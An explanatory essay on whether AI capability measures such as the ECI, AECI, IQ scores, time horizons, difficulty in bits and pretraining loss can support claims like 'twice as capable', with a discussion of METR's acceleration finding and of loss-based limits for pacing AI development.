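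Epoch explains WeirdML differently. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not trained them for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Four series are too few to decide between these explanations, but Epoch itself warns that the speed-up may not extend beyond fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

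In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no bend that year, but their line became about twice as steep in late 2025. This is evidence against a simple kink in the ECI, which should have bent both companies' lines at the same scores. OpenAI's best models went from about 129 to 137 points around the time of the bend. Anthropic's passed through the same levels between June 2024 and February 2025, but they improved by about 12 points a year before October 2024 and 13 or 14 in the year after.

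The frontier, meaning the best score by any developer, bends whenever a fast improver overtakes a slower one, even if no developer has sped up. The growth rate of a total can rise in a similar way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies looks nearly straight on a logarithmic chart, yet it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He attributes this to the growing share of Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- or fourfold. If one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second.

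### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

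The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a lower figure, 1.4, perhaps because the AECI had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

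A ratio of 1.9 implies that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. This compares gains at different levels of the scale, so it needs equal intervals. For the speed-up to be an illusion, an AECI point gained after October 2025 would have to represent, on average, only about half as much capability as one gained before. The bend result makes that hard to believe if the speed-up was sudden, because a smooth rescaling can't suddenly halve the value of a point. If the value fell steadily as scores rose, it would have to fall by about 95% within the year to bring the average down to half. A fall of a little over 60% would be enough to reduce the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.3, and that is harder to rule out.

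It is unclear whether the change was a sharp bend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and found that the data also fitted a jump at the arrival of Mythos, a new class of Anthropic model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

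A single model can affect the trend in Epoch's public scores. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The rate after that depends on which model is used as the endpoint.

| Last model counted | Release date | Points a year since September 2025 | Ratio to earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
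| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 18.0 | 1.4 |

Fable 5 came out only 12 days after Opus 4.8. A line fitted to all the models would be less erratic than these endpoint comparisons. Still, all three ratios are above 1, so the direction of the change seems more certain than its size.

METR had other evidence that it found more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it as confidential information that could help competitors. METR's conclusion may therefore have more support than the AECI figures provide, but outsiders can't check. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim leaves out two qualifications in METR's headline finding, which compared the recent pace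 with an average over 19 months and applied to well-specified tasks. The article does mention the well-specified tasks further down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how far the finding extends to more complex work.

No choice of axis can show what caused the speed-up, because both proposed explanations predict a steeper line. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that the bend in Anthropic's trend may just be the same gain from training reasoning models that OpenAI had a year earlier.

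### Charts with compute on the horizontal axis

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, did not cause the speed-up. Researchers often plot scores against compute instead of dates, usually on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a model scores 40 after 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, 50 after 10²⁵ and 60 after 10²⁶. The points form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis they form a curve that flattens sharply, because the second 10-point gain took ten times as many extra operations as the first. It is correct to say both that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points and that each extra operation adds less than the one before. Compute is a ratio scale, so both horizontal axes are sound, but whether the two 10-point gains are equal gains in capability depends on what kind of scale the score is.

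If compute grows by the same factor every year, a trend has the same shape whether it is plotted against date or the logarithm of compute. If that factor rises over time, progress can accelerate when plotted against date but follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Compute also provides a unit for algorithmic progress. A model's **effective compute** is the computation an older reference method would need to match its score. If a new method scores 50 after 10²⁴ operations and the old one needs 10²⁵ to do the same, the new method is ten times as efficient on that test. This factor depends only on the two scores being equal, so it stays the same under any order-preserving change of the scores. But Lewis warns that ten times the effective compute does not make a model ten times as capable.

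Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses effective compute to work out what METR's finding implies for researchers. She treats overall capability as training compute multiplied by efficiency gains. If compute is growing no faster than before, efficiency gains must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding these gains takes both labour and experiments, and in her simple model the labour speed-up is the square of the efficiency speed-up, or 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

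This calculation assumes that each AECI point represents the same multiplication of effective compute, and squaring the speed-up in efficiency gains magnifies any error. Her factors of 2.5 to 3 for that speed-up imply that efficiency gains account for half to two thirds of normal progress. If overall progress sped up by METR's alternative estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, efficiency gains would have sped up by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, and labour by only about 2.6 to 3.2 before the final adjustment.

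### Extending the line

Forecasts depend on the axis because people tend to extend straight lines, and a line that is straight on one axis is curved on another. If a score was 10 last year and is 20 now, a straight line reaches 80 in six years on a linear axis but in two years on a logarithmic one.

More data may not settle which curve to extend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four curves to METR's results, using a version of item response theory that measures ability on the same logarithmic scale as human time. All four fitted about equally well. These are the average dates on which the curves reach a 50% chance of success on very long tasks.

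| Path of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in the horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year mark comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses it as a sign that AI can automate coding. The 95% interval for the date when AI reaches 125-year tasks runs from June 2031 to October 2033 for the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. Moss considers all the intervals too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

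A commenter familiar with METR's data replied that the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit better if the data included results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. Moss then added older results and found that the fits still differed little, though all the smooth curves fit poorly around a kink in the data.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The data barely changed the dates Moss had assumed at the start, so they provided almost no information about whether or when this would happen.

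The dates also depend on how success is defined. An 80% horizon could refer to tasks of average difficulty for their length or to tasks picked at random. The second definition is stricter, because a few very hard tasks pull the success rate down. On the straight line, it moves the projected date for one-month tasks from February 2029 to October 2030. Moss first thought that METR's published figures used the easier definition, but withdrew the claim after METR's researchers explained that their method is closer to the stricter one.

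Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly a reasonable extrapolation can go wrong. In January she predicted what METR's longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20. Because progress might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

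Cotra's new evidence was stronger on the direction of progress than on its size. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but nobody could tell how much better, so the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. Cotra relied more on what AI agents had done. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once each, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and other agents had written a web browser and a C compiler.

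The size of her revision depends on the axis. In hours, the new figure is more than four times the old one. In doublings from five hours, it is not quite twice the old one, at 4.3 instead of 2.3.

Cotra also doubts that hours will mean the same thing for tasks this long. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide between people, but a project that takes months can usually be split into parts that people work on in parallel. If so, an AI system that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks might complete much longer projects by splitting them up, and a horizon of 125 years would not require 125 years of indivisible work.

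## Can one AI model be twice as capable as another, or have an IQ?

One AI model can solve twice as many problems as another or finish a job in half the time, but "twice as capable" has no definite meaning until someone names a task and a unit. An AI model can also get an IQ score, but the score lacks most of what makes a person's IQ informative.

Claims that one model is several times better than another are usually about a count. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI agent that gathers and summarises information, represented "a nearly threefold jump in performance" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Earlier models had answered about 9% of the questions correctly, so the new agent answered roughly 26% correctly. The number of correct answers nearly tripled, while the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 3.6 and the number of questions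 missed fell by only 19%. None of these figures measures how many times better the agent is at research.

Comparisons with people have the same problem. LMIQ (2026), a benchmark in beta testing, describes leading AI models as about 10% as accurate as people, 5 times less time-efficient and 100 times less energy-efficient. Even if these preliminary figures are right, people are 10, 5 or 100 times as good as AI, depending on whether one measures accuracy, time or energy.

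A model can also have twice another's odds of winning a vote on Arena, or twice its time horizon. These are true ratios of odds and minutes, but not of capability.

### How an IQ is made

The Q in IQ stands for "quotient". Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as a typical nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. That child's ratio of mental age to actual age was 1.5 times that of a child with an IQ of 100.

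Modern testers no longer divide ages. They give the test to a large sample of people, the **norm group**, and rank the raw scores. They then convert each rank to a place on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a share q of the norm group scores lower than you, your IQ is

$$\text{IQ}=100+15\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Here are some results from an imaginary test with 35 questions.

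| Right answers | People who score lower | Standard deviations above the mean | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 24 | 84.1% | 1 | 115 |
| 28 | 97.7% | 2 | 130 |
| 30 | 99.87% | 3 | 145 |

Moving from one row to the next takes 6, 4 and then 2 more right answers, but each step adds 15 IQ points. The steps are equal in points because the testers chose a normal curve, not because anyone found equal increases in intelligence. If the testers had instead spread the ranks evenly between 50 and 150, the same four people would have IQs of 100, 134, 148 and 150. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis says that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by stipulation. Newer tests often use item response theory, but their intervals depend on the function assumed to link ability to the chance of a right answer.

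An IQ of 150 means that someone outscored all but about one person in 2,300. It does not mean the person is 1.5 times as intelligent as average. If the scale instead had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, IQs of 100 and 150 would become 500 and 833, a ratio of 1.67. If the mean were zero, as Lewis points out, anyone above average would be "infinitely" smarter than average.

For the same reason, it is meaningless to calculate IQ points per dollar. Suppose one AI model has an IQ of 110 and costs $1 per task, and another has an IQ of 130 and costs $2. The first looks like better value, with 110 points per dollar against 65. But if we set the mean to zero by subtracting 100 from both IQs, the second looks better, with 15 points per dollar against 10.

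Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) describes a rise in the top AI IQ score from 135 to 145 as "exponential growth", but two points can't show whether growth is exponential. The score rose by 7%, and a score of 145 is about seven times rarer among people than 135 (one person in 740 rather than one in 100), but neither figure measures how much ability grew.

### Three models with an IQ of 136

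OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have all received an IQ of 136, but on three different tests. The models came out over a period of more than a year and are not equally capable.

The o3 score comes from Tracking AI, a project by Maxim Lott that gives IQ questions to AI models. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, the model scored 136 on a public online test from Mensa Norway but 116 on Tracking AI's own unpublished questions. Among people, 136 would be higher than 99% of scores and 116 higher than 86%. The two results may differ because the model saw the public questions during training, or because the tests may not be equally hard.

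Lott wrote the unpublished questions to check for memorised answers. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that an earlier model, o1, answered 25 of the 35 public questions correctly and kept a clear lead over other models on the unpublished ones. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain all of o1's lead.

GPT-5.6 scored an IQ of 136 on the unpublished questions. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that it was the first language model to score above 130 on them. Claude Fable 5 came next with 130. The article also warns that these scores mainly reflect abstract reasoning and pattern recognition, not factual accuracy, tool use or long-term planning.

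GPT-5.5's score comes from AI IQ, a website that converts scores on 12 AI benchmarks into IQs instead of giving models an IQ test (VentureBeat, 2026). Its creator, Ryan Shea, converts the scores using "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". The site sorts the benchmarks into four areas, such as mathematics and programming, and averages the four results. The top score rose from about 75 in October 2023 to about 135 in early 2026, but the size of that rise depends on Shea's curves, and flatter ones would have shown a smaller rise from the same benchmark results. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an IQ of about 131 on this site and 141 on a Tracking AI ranking.

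Converting scores on other tests to IQs is unreliable even for people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* quotes a complaint about a website that converts percentiles on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, directly into IQs. SAT scores and IQs correlate at about 0.8 to 0.85, so people who score two standard deviations above the mean on the SAT would have an average IQ of about 124 to 126, not the 130 that direct conversion would give. Nobody knows the corresponding correlation for a benchmark such as FrontierMath, because few people have taken both the benchmark and an IQ test.

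### What the score leaves out

The claim that an AI model is "smarter than 99% of people" depends on who was in the test's norm group. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* distinguishes the organisation's authorised, supervised test from its online home test, which is for practice. Mensa International offers an online practice test, created by some Mensa Norway members, "for entertainment purposes only". Even with a perfect norm group, the percentile would compare an AI model with people, not with other AI models.

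A person's rank on an IQ test is useful mainly because it helps predict how well that person does at other things. Lewis argues that a single number can summarise human ability fairly well because human brains are similar, and that the same is true of language models. But he expects the number to be much less informative if language models take human tests or people take AI benchmarks. For example, he suggests that a bat scientist might find that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious biosonar.

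For example, we would expect someone with an IQ of 136 to be able to read a clock. A commentator quoted by VentureBeat said GPT-5.5 failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of that skill. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that AI models get right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%, so it got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once.

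People can also do badly on a test for reasons that don't affect AI models. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, a clinical psychologist says that ChatGPT didn't show test anxiety, poor concentration or lack of effort. A human norm group includes people with these problems.

The IQ results still support the modest claim that GPT-5.6 did better on Tracking AI's unpublished puzzles than any other model tested. That comparison is useful even without IQ scores.

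### Scales that start at zero

To say that one model is twice as capable as another, we need a ratio scale of ability. Ideally, the scale shouldn't depend on which people or AI models took the test.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts by rating test questions on 18 scales. Each scale measures how much a question demands of one ability, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject or understanding what other people believe. Level 0 means the question doesn't require the ability, and the levels rise to "5+". For instance, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

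A language model rated 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, using the written descriptions of the levels. The researchers then tested 15 language models and plotted each one's success against the level of demand, which gave every model a profile of 18 abilities. Unlike an IQ or an ECI score, the profile doesn't depend on how other test-takers did. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models were better at logic, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds.

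We can also use the profiles to predict failures. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect the model to fail because its second ability is too low. One of the 18 scales measures the volume of work, because putting ten easy sums into one question makes a mistake more likely without requiring more skill at arithmetic.

The zero on these scales is much less arbitrary than the zero on an IQ scale, but that doesn't show that level 4 is twice level 2. If we squared every level, for both models and questions, level 4 would become four times level 2, and the model in the example would still fail for the same reason. Successful predictions of this kind therefore can't show that the levels are evenly spaced.

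### Measuring difficulty in bits

José Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on the 18 scales, has since tried to measure difficulty in a physical-looking unit. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, presents a test called C-test ONE, in which AI models continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F. (These are the first letters of the chemical symbols of the elements, so the next is N, for neon.)

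A small language model, the **reference machine**, sets the difficulty. If it can't continue a sequence unaided, a program looks for the cheapest hint that lets it succeed, such as "chemical elements". The less probable the reference machine finds the words of the hint, the more bits the hint costs. The difficulty also includes the length of the reference machine's output:

$$\text{difficulty}=\text{bits in the cheapest hint}+\log_2(\text{tokens generated})$$

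A hint with a probability of one in 1,000 adds about 10 bits to a question's difficulty, and generating 1,000 tokens adds another 10. The total is the logarithm of the effort needed to find the answer by systematic search, so each extra bit doubles the effort. The test can therefore rate questions that no current model can answer, as long as the reference machine can answer them with a hint. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate falls to 50%.

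If bits form a ratio scale, switching to another reference machine should multiply every model's ability by the same number. The Kelvin scale relates in this way to the Rankine scale, which also starts at absolute zero but uses Fahrenheit-sized degrees. Hernández-Orallo checked this with 12 AI models and three reference machines. The abilities measured with any two machines had a correlation of at least 0.985, and the lines relating them passed within 7 bits of zero. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with the larger Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needed hints totalling more bits.

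This check would have failed if one machine had added 100 bits to every model's ability, because the ratios would then have depended heavily on the choice of machine. We can see how stable the ratios are by estimating abilities from the difficulties at which the fitted curves cross two thirds and one third.

| Ability in bits | Qwen3-14B as reference | Qwen3-8B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
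|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 27 | 8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has 1.8 to 2.0 times the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the reference machine. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing that one model is twice as able as another. But GPT-5.6 Sol has 9 to 19 times the ability of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and whether Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks higher also depends on the machine. A correlation of 0.985 across 12 models is compatible with large disagreements about particular pairs.

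The evidence for a shared zero is also weaker than it looks. The fitting procedure adds artificial data points that assume perfect success at zero difficulty. Two of the 12 models are so weak that their abilities are near zero with every machine, which helps pull the lines through the origin. Without these two models, the correlations fall to between 0.94 and 0.98 and the position of the zero is less certain. Measurements of individual questions also agree much less across machines than measurements of the models' abilities. One question measures 12 bits with Qwen3-14B and 103 with Phi-4, and another measures 97 with Qwen3-14B and 12 with Phi-4.

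Even perfect proportionality between machines wouldn't establish what "twice as capable" means. If abilities on one machine are always 1.46 times those on another, their squares are always 2.13 times as large, so the squares would pass the same check. On the squared scale, GPT-5.6 Sol would be three to four times as able as Claude Haiku 4.5. In search effort, the 73-bit difference between the two models on the first machine is a factor of about 10²².

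The zero also depends on a convention. If we counted each generated token as 1,000 computing steps instead of one, every difficulty and ability would rise by about 10 bits. On the first machine, GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would then be about 9 times that of Qwen2.5-1.5B instead of 17 times.

Hernández-Orallo calls the comparison "just an empirical check" and suggests testing how ability in bits relates to the computation used to train and run a model. A simple law connecting the two would be a better reason to measure ability in bits rather than by the square of that number. But the law would still only cover the ability to continue sequences, and people who ask how capable a model is are usually thinking of other tasks.

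### Twice as fast as Usain Bolt

A sprinter twice as fast as Usain Bolt would run 100 metres in about 5 seconds, but, as Lewis points out, it is hard to say what a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would do. AI capability is more like footballing skill than sprinting speed. Lewis considers a deflationary view, on which we have various measures of AI but there is no further fact about which one gives the true amount of capability. On this view, we can't say how many times as capable one model is as another until we specify the task and the unit.

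Even for a single task, the meaning of "twice as capable" depends on the unit. A company can make a model respond twice as fast by running it on more hardware, but few people would call the model twice as clever. Speed can still make one model more useful than another. Lewis notes that getting an answer from GPT-4 within a second is generally much better than waiting a year for one from GPT-5.

He doesn't fully accept the deflationary view. If every definition were equally good, we could define musicianship as the number of notes someone can play per second, which is plainly a bad definition. Some measures of AI capability can be better than others even if none of them gives a true multiple.

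A theory of capability might eventually supply the missing scale. "Twice as hot" had no clear meaning either until physicists developed thermodynamics. Lewis thinks this will be harder for AI. The liquids in early thermometers expanded almost evenly over ordinary temperatures, whereas AI measures can differ as much as a straight line and an exponential curve. Physicists could also check their thermometers against freezing and boiling water, but AI researchers have few such fixed points.

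## Which decisions need more than a ranking of models?

Setting a pace for AI progress, spacing out a series of limits and weighing a model's benefits against its costs all need more than a ranking. A ranking is enough for choosing the better of two models, and for a single safety threshold if the score stays comparable from one version to the next.

| Decision | What the score must provide | Example |
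|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two models | Order | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o on the ECI |
| Enforce a safety threshold | Order, and comparability between versions | Safeguards for any model that can help novices build biological weapons |
| Space limits evenly | Equal intervals | A proposal by OpenAI's leaders to limit AI's abilities in steps |
| Set or check a pace | Equal intervals | The claim that the ECI has grown almost twice as fast since 2024 |
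| Weigh benefits against costs | A unit of value | $36.83 or $13.29 for nearly the same score on a coding test |

Even the order of two models can be uncertain. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 and GPT-4o at 128.8, but GPT-4o's interval extends to 130.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because it anchors the scale.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, some developers set safety thresholds by specifying in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. A developer then has to know only whether a model has crossed the threshold. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level.

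The limit must stay at the same level of capability, though. GPT-4o scores 128.8 on Epoch's index but 127 on Anthropic's version, the AECI, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A limit of 128 would stop GPT-4o on Epoch's index but not on the AECI.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up. If experts choose each limit because of what a model at that level could do, a ranking of models is enough. If they put a limit every 10 points on a capability scale, the steps are equal increases in capability only if the scale has equal intervals. A target pace of 10 points a year also depends on equal intervals, and so does the finding in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has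 sped up* that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

Rankings are sometimes enough even when a decision involves cost. Willison's *Aider polyglot leaderboard* compares models on a coding test from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 completed 61.7% of the tasks for $186.50, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 64.9% for $36.83, so a buyer can reject o1 without putting a dollar value on a percentage point. But a combination of DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 64.0% for $13.29. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better buy than that combination only if an extra percentage point is worth more than about $26 to the buyer.

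### Loss, perplexity and the unknown floor

A proposal from November 2026 is a test case for these distinctions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity or, equivalently, pretraining loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

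Pretraining is the first main stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all N tokens of a test text:

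$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1, its losses on them are 1, 1, 2 and 0 bits. The average loss is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and the perplexity is 2, the same as if each token were one of two equally likely options.

Pachocki describes language models as compressors, because a better predictor can store a text in fewer bits. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the fullest account of the companies' figures. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. If both models divide text into the same tokens, storing 1,000 tokens takes about 1,304 bits with GPT-4o and 1,098 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

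Loss is a ratio scale when used to measure storage, but halving GPT-4o's loss would cut its perplexity by only about a third, from 2.47 to 1.57.

However, even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can predict every word that a person will write. Nobody knows this minimum, or floor, but on OpenAI's text it is probably below 0.732, the loss of an unreleased OpenAI model. The table shows how much of the avoidable loss (the loss above the floor) OpenAI removed between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, for several possible values of the floor.

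| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss, GPT-4o | Avoidable loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.761 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 70% |

An unknown floor affects any claim about how close pretraining has come to perfection, but not the difference between the two models, which is 0.143 in every row.

### The case for loss

A single limit needs only an order, so none of this matters much there. Loss also has advantages. As 机器之心 summarises Pachocki's argument, it sums up many abilities in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Companies can also measure it before the second main stage of training, reinforcement learning (RL), in which rewards teach a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

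*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Raschka stresses that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well it still tracks models' apparent performance in practice.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published the losses of his own company's models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it can't reflect what a model learns from RL.

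### Equal losses, unequal models

These are the figures from Kaplan's article, as 机器之心 reports them. Lower losses and higher AECI scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

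GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score. An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Loss is a ratio scale of how well a pretrained model predicts text, but it isn't even an ordinal scale of how capable the finished model is. Converting loss to perplexity or subtracting the right floor can't fix this, because neither changes the order of the models. The AECI has problems too, and a different mix of benchmarks might put GPT-4.5 closer to o3. But o3's 12-point lead is large, and RL explains it.

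The problem extends beyond a few odd pairs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's losses differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

In 2026 the two measures have moved together more closely. Here are Anthropic's latest models, including two that it hasn't released.

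| Model | Loss | AECI | Gain in AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 2.0 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 | 2.4 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 | 4.5 |

Both measures give the same order, which a limit requires, but the spacing differs. Each step lowers the loss by 0.006, but the last step adds about twice as many index points as either of the others. Evenly spaced limits on loss would therefore be unevenly spaced on the index, though part of the difference may be measurement error.

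OpenAI's figures show a larger mismatch. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the company's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable speed-up in the ECI.

If the index were a smooth transformation of the loss, a sharp bend in one would appear in the other with nearly the same ratio between the slopes. It doesn't, so the index must depend on something besides loss, and RL is the obvious candidate. A year's progress could therefore stay within a limit such as "no more than twice last year's pace" on one measure but exceed it on the other.

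### Why companies can't compare their losses

Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but they are only 3 points apart on the AECI. The threefold difference in loss doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5.2 predicts text three times as well.

OpenAI measured its losses on a held-out set of its own code. Some text is much easier to predict than other text, so losses on different test sets aren't comparable. Companies could all use the same set, but OpenAI may not want to share its private code, and any company that had the set could train on it.

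The unit differs too, because companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models each need 300 bits to store the same 1,000 characters. If the first divides them into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their losses are 1.2 and 1.5 bits per token, although they predict the text equally well. Per character, both losses are 0.3 bits. The same problem can affect comparisons between one company's models. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that its chart may not correct for the change.

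Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if companies' losses can't be compared at first, because the path within each family of models matters most. Following each family separately is enough to see whether a company is getting faster, but a common limit, such as a loss of 0.7, requires losses that can be compared across companies. Each company could promise to stop 0.02 below its present loss, but the promises wouldn't be equally strict.

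### A limit that companies could avoid

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, and letting the format of the test data differ from the format the model was trained on. None of these changes has to make the finished model weaker. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but to lower its index score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

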